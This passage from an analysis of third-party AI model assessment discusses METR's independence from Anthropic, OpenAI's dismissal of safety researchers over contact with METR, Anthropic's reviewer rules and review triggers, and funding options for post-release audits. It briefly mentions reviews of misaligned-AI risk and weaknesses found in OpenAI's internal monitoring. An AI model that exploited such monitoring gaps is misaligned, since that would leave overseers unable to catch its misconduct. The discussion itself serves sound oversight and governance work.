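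An assessor needs less cooperation from the developer to recheck a released model's risk tier than to test an unreleased model, because it can buy ordinary access and try a new scaffold without asking permission. It would still lack the versions with fewer safeguards, so refusals could hide some of what the model can do.

### Jobs, friendships and talking to insiders

Barnes wrote that the high pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. It could also make an assessor's staff reluctant to annoy a company they may want to join. No published evidence shows that this has softened any of METR's findings, but such an effect would be hard to detect.

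Government staff and advisers can move to developers too. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic in 2026 and at first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. A House of Commons committee wrote a letter raising concerns about the two roles. After Clifford resigned from ARIA, Liam Byrne, the chair of another parliamentary committee, asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies. Clifford did not test models, but an official who does could also take a job with a developer.

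SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between embedded assessors and the supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

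METR can publish a criticism but, as Gyges says, has no legal authority to make Anthropic act on it. The claim that METR is no meaningful check goes too far, because in its reviews METR has published information about Anthropic's evidence that the company had not disclosed.

Assessors also need a developer's staff to speak to them frankly. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared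 the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule while telling an assessor something it needed to know. Despite the dispute, METR published on 22 October the weaknesses that it and the research group Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Any effect on what OpenAI's staff tell assessors in future would be harder to see. Developers and assessors could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing which employees may discuss which subjects, and by protecting those who keep to the agreement. Anthropic's policy protects staff from retaliation for reporting breaches of the policy, but that rule concerns internal reports.

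### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has detailed rules on who may formally review its risk reports. Version 3.4 sets these conditions:

- **Money.** The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.
- **Relationships.** The reviewers and their managers may not have relatives, romantic partners or housemates at Anthropic.
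- **Candour.** Reviewers should have reasons to be frank. Anthropic should not choose a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it.
- **Approval.** Anthropic selects the reviewers, but must consult its board and obtain approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

The rule on relationships deals with part of Gyges's objection, since Gyges says that living with or dating an employee would disqualify an accountant. The rule doesn't cover friendships or a shared office. The rule on candour is fairly weak because of the word "entirely", which means an assessor that got 90% of its income from AI companies could satisfy it. METR's revenue satisfies the rule more easily, but much of METR's influence comes from work that needs developers' cooperation.

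The publication terms are stronger. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions. They must also say publicly whether the redactions in the public version are justified and whether any of them are relevant to a disagreement with the company.

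The external review is unlikely to change the decision it examines. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

### Does the November judgement make a review mandatory?

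Anthropic must complete an external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can make that judgement. The trust can also request a review at any time.

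Anthropic based its November statement that it had met the research threshold on its overall progress and on future models, not on any current model. Read narrowly, this means Anthropic has not yet called any particular model highly capable. But the policy says the threshold is meant to reflect the definition of a highly capable model, so a broader reading would count the models behind the acceleration.

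The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better. If the company's research is speeding up enough to meet the threshold, outsiders have more reason to want a review, whichever model is responsible. But the duty did not come into force automatically in November, because it applies to a risk report and the August report came out before Anthropic reached its conclusion. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. Under version 3.4, that report would have to be reviewed if Anthropic accepts that it covers a highly capable model and someone with the power to decide finds it significantly redacted.

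Anthropic began using outside reviewers before it was required to. METR reviewed the August report's section on misaligned AI systems in October, 67 days after the report came out, and its section on automated research in November, after 83 days. A mandatory review would have to cover every section, including the one on chemical and biological weapons, and would aim for comments within 30 days.

The rule lets Anthropic avoid a mandatory review by publishing more evidence, which would help everyone, or by concluding that no model has crossed the threshold. A regulator could remove the incentive to find that none has by requiring a review whenever a report is significantly redacted, whatever the company concludes about its models.

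### Who should pay for checks after release?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer, but does not yet recommend one. Its many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits, though the paper notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

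Their proposal would make the payment question more pressing. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so it should lapse when its main assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic deep reviews with reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring. Somebody would have to pay for all this long after the launch:

| Who pays the assessor | Likely to fund repeated checks? | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
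|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Only if a law or contract requires them | The developer, and its customers through prices | The assessor wants to be hired again |
| Insurers | Yes, usually when a policy comes up for renewal | Developers or users, through premiums | Insurers care only about losses they cover |
| A pool run by a regulator | Yes, if the regulator schedules them | Developers, through fixed fees | The regulator may lack staff or money |
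| An industry levy | Yes, because income does not depend on launches | All developers that pay the levy | Developers may control how the money is spent |
| Business customers | Yes, for products they keep using | The customers | Others can use the results without paying |

A developer has the most reason to pay for an outside assessment before launch, when a good report helps sell the product. A later assessment can only confirm what customers already believe or bring bad news. If developers continue to pay, a contract could require them to deposit before release the money for several years of assessments, so that cancelling later ones would save them nothing.

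Insurers would have a reason to find out that a system had become more dangerous, because they would pay for some of the damage. But an insurer that covers at most $1 billion loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so it would spend too little on preventing the worst disasters. Insurers may also avoid the risk by not covering it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

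Business customers would probably pay to learn whether a product is reliable or leaks their data. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether strangers could use it to make a weapon. One customer could also buy an audit and share it with the rest, a problem that once arose with investors' rating manuals.

A levy or a regulator's pool is therefore better suited to rechecking risk tiers. It need not cost much. Reviewing 45 released models twice a year would cost $4.5 million at $50,000 a review, the figure used earlier to work out review intervals. If the nine developers with capability thresholds split this equally, each would pay $500,000. A single $5 million laboratory study would more than double the total. A levy based on revenue would be fairer to small developers than equal shares. An independent body should decide how to spend the money, because otherwise the companies could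 collectively choose lenient assessors.

Even if assessors are paid from a common fund, the audited company could still choose them. Raji and colleagues describe being selected, paid and employed by the audited company as separate ways an auditor can be compromised. An oversight board like the one they propose could assign auditors, which would prevent companies from shopping for a favorable one. Anthropic's arrangement only partly limits the company's control over selection, because the trust can reject a reviewer but the company still proposes one.

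Assigning assessors would not by itself fund repeated checks. A board could charge developers a fixed fee for each review, as Gujarat's regulator did for pollution audits, or use public money. In the audit systems Raji and colleagues surveyed, public inspectors with limited capacity tended to act on complaints or signs of risk instead of inspecting everyone. A board with a small budget might likewise respond to triggers and neglect scheduled reviews, so its rules should reserve money for both.

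A board would also need enough qualified assessors to choose from, which could be difficult while so few have experience with confidential models. And it would need a legal right of access. Every audit system in the survey gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Without such a right, an AI developer that disliked the board's choice could withhold the model.
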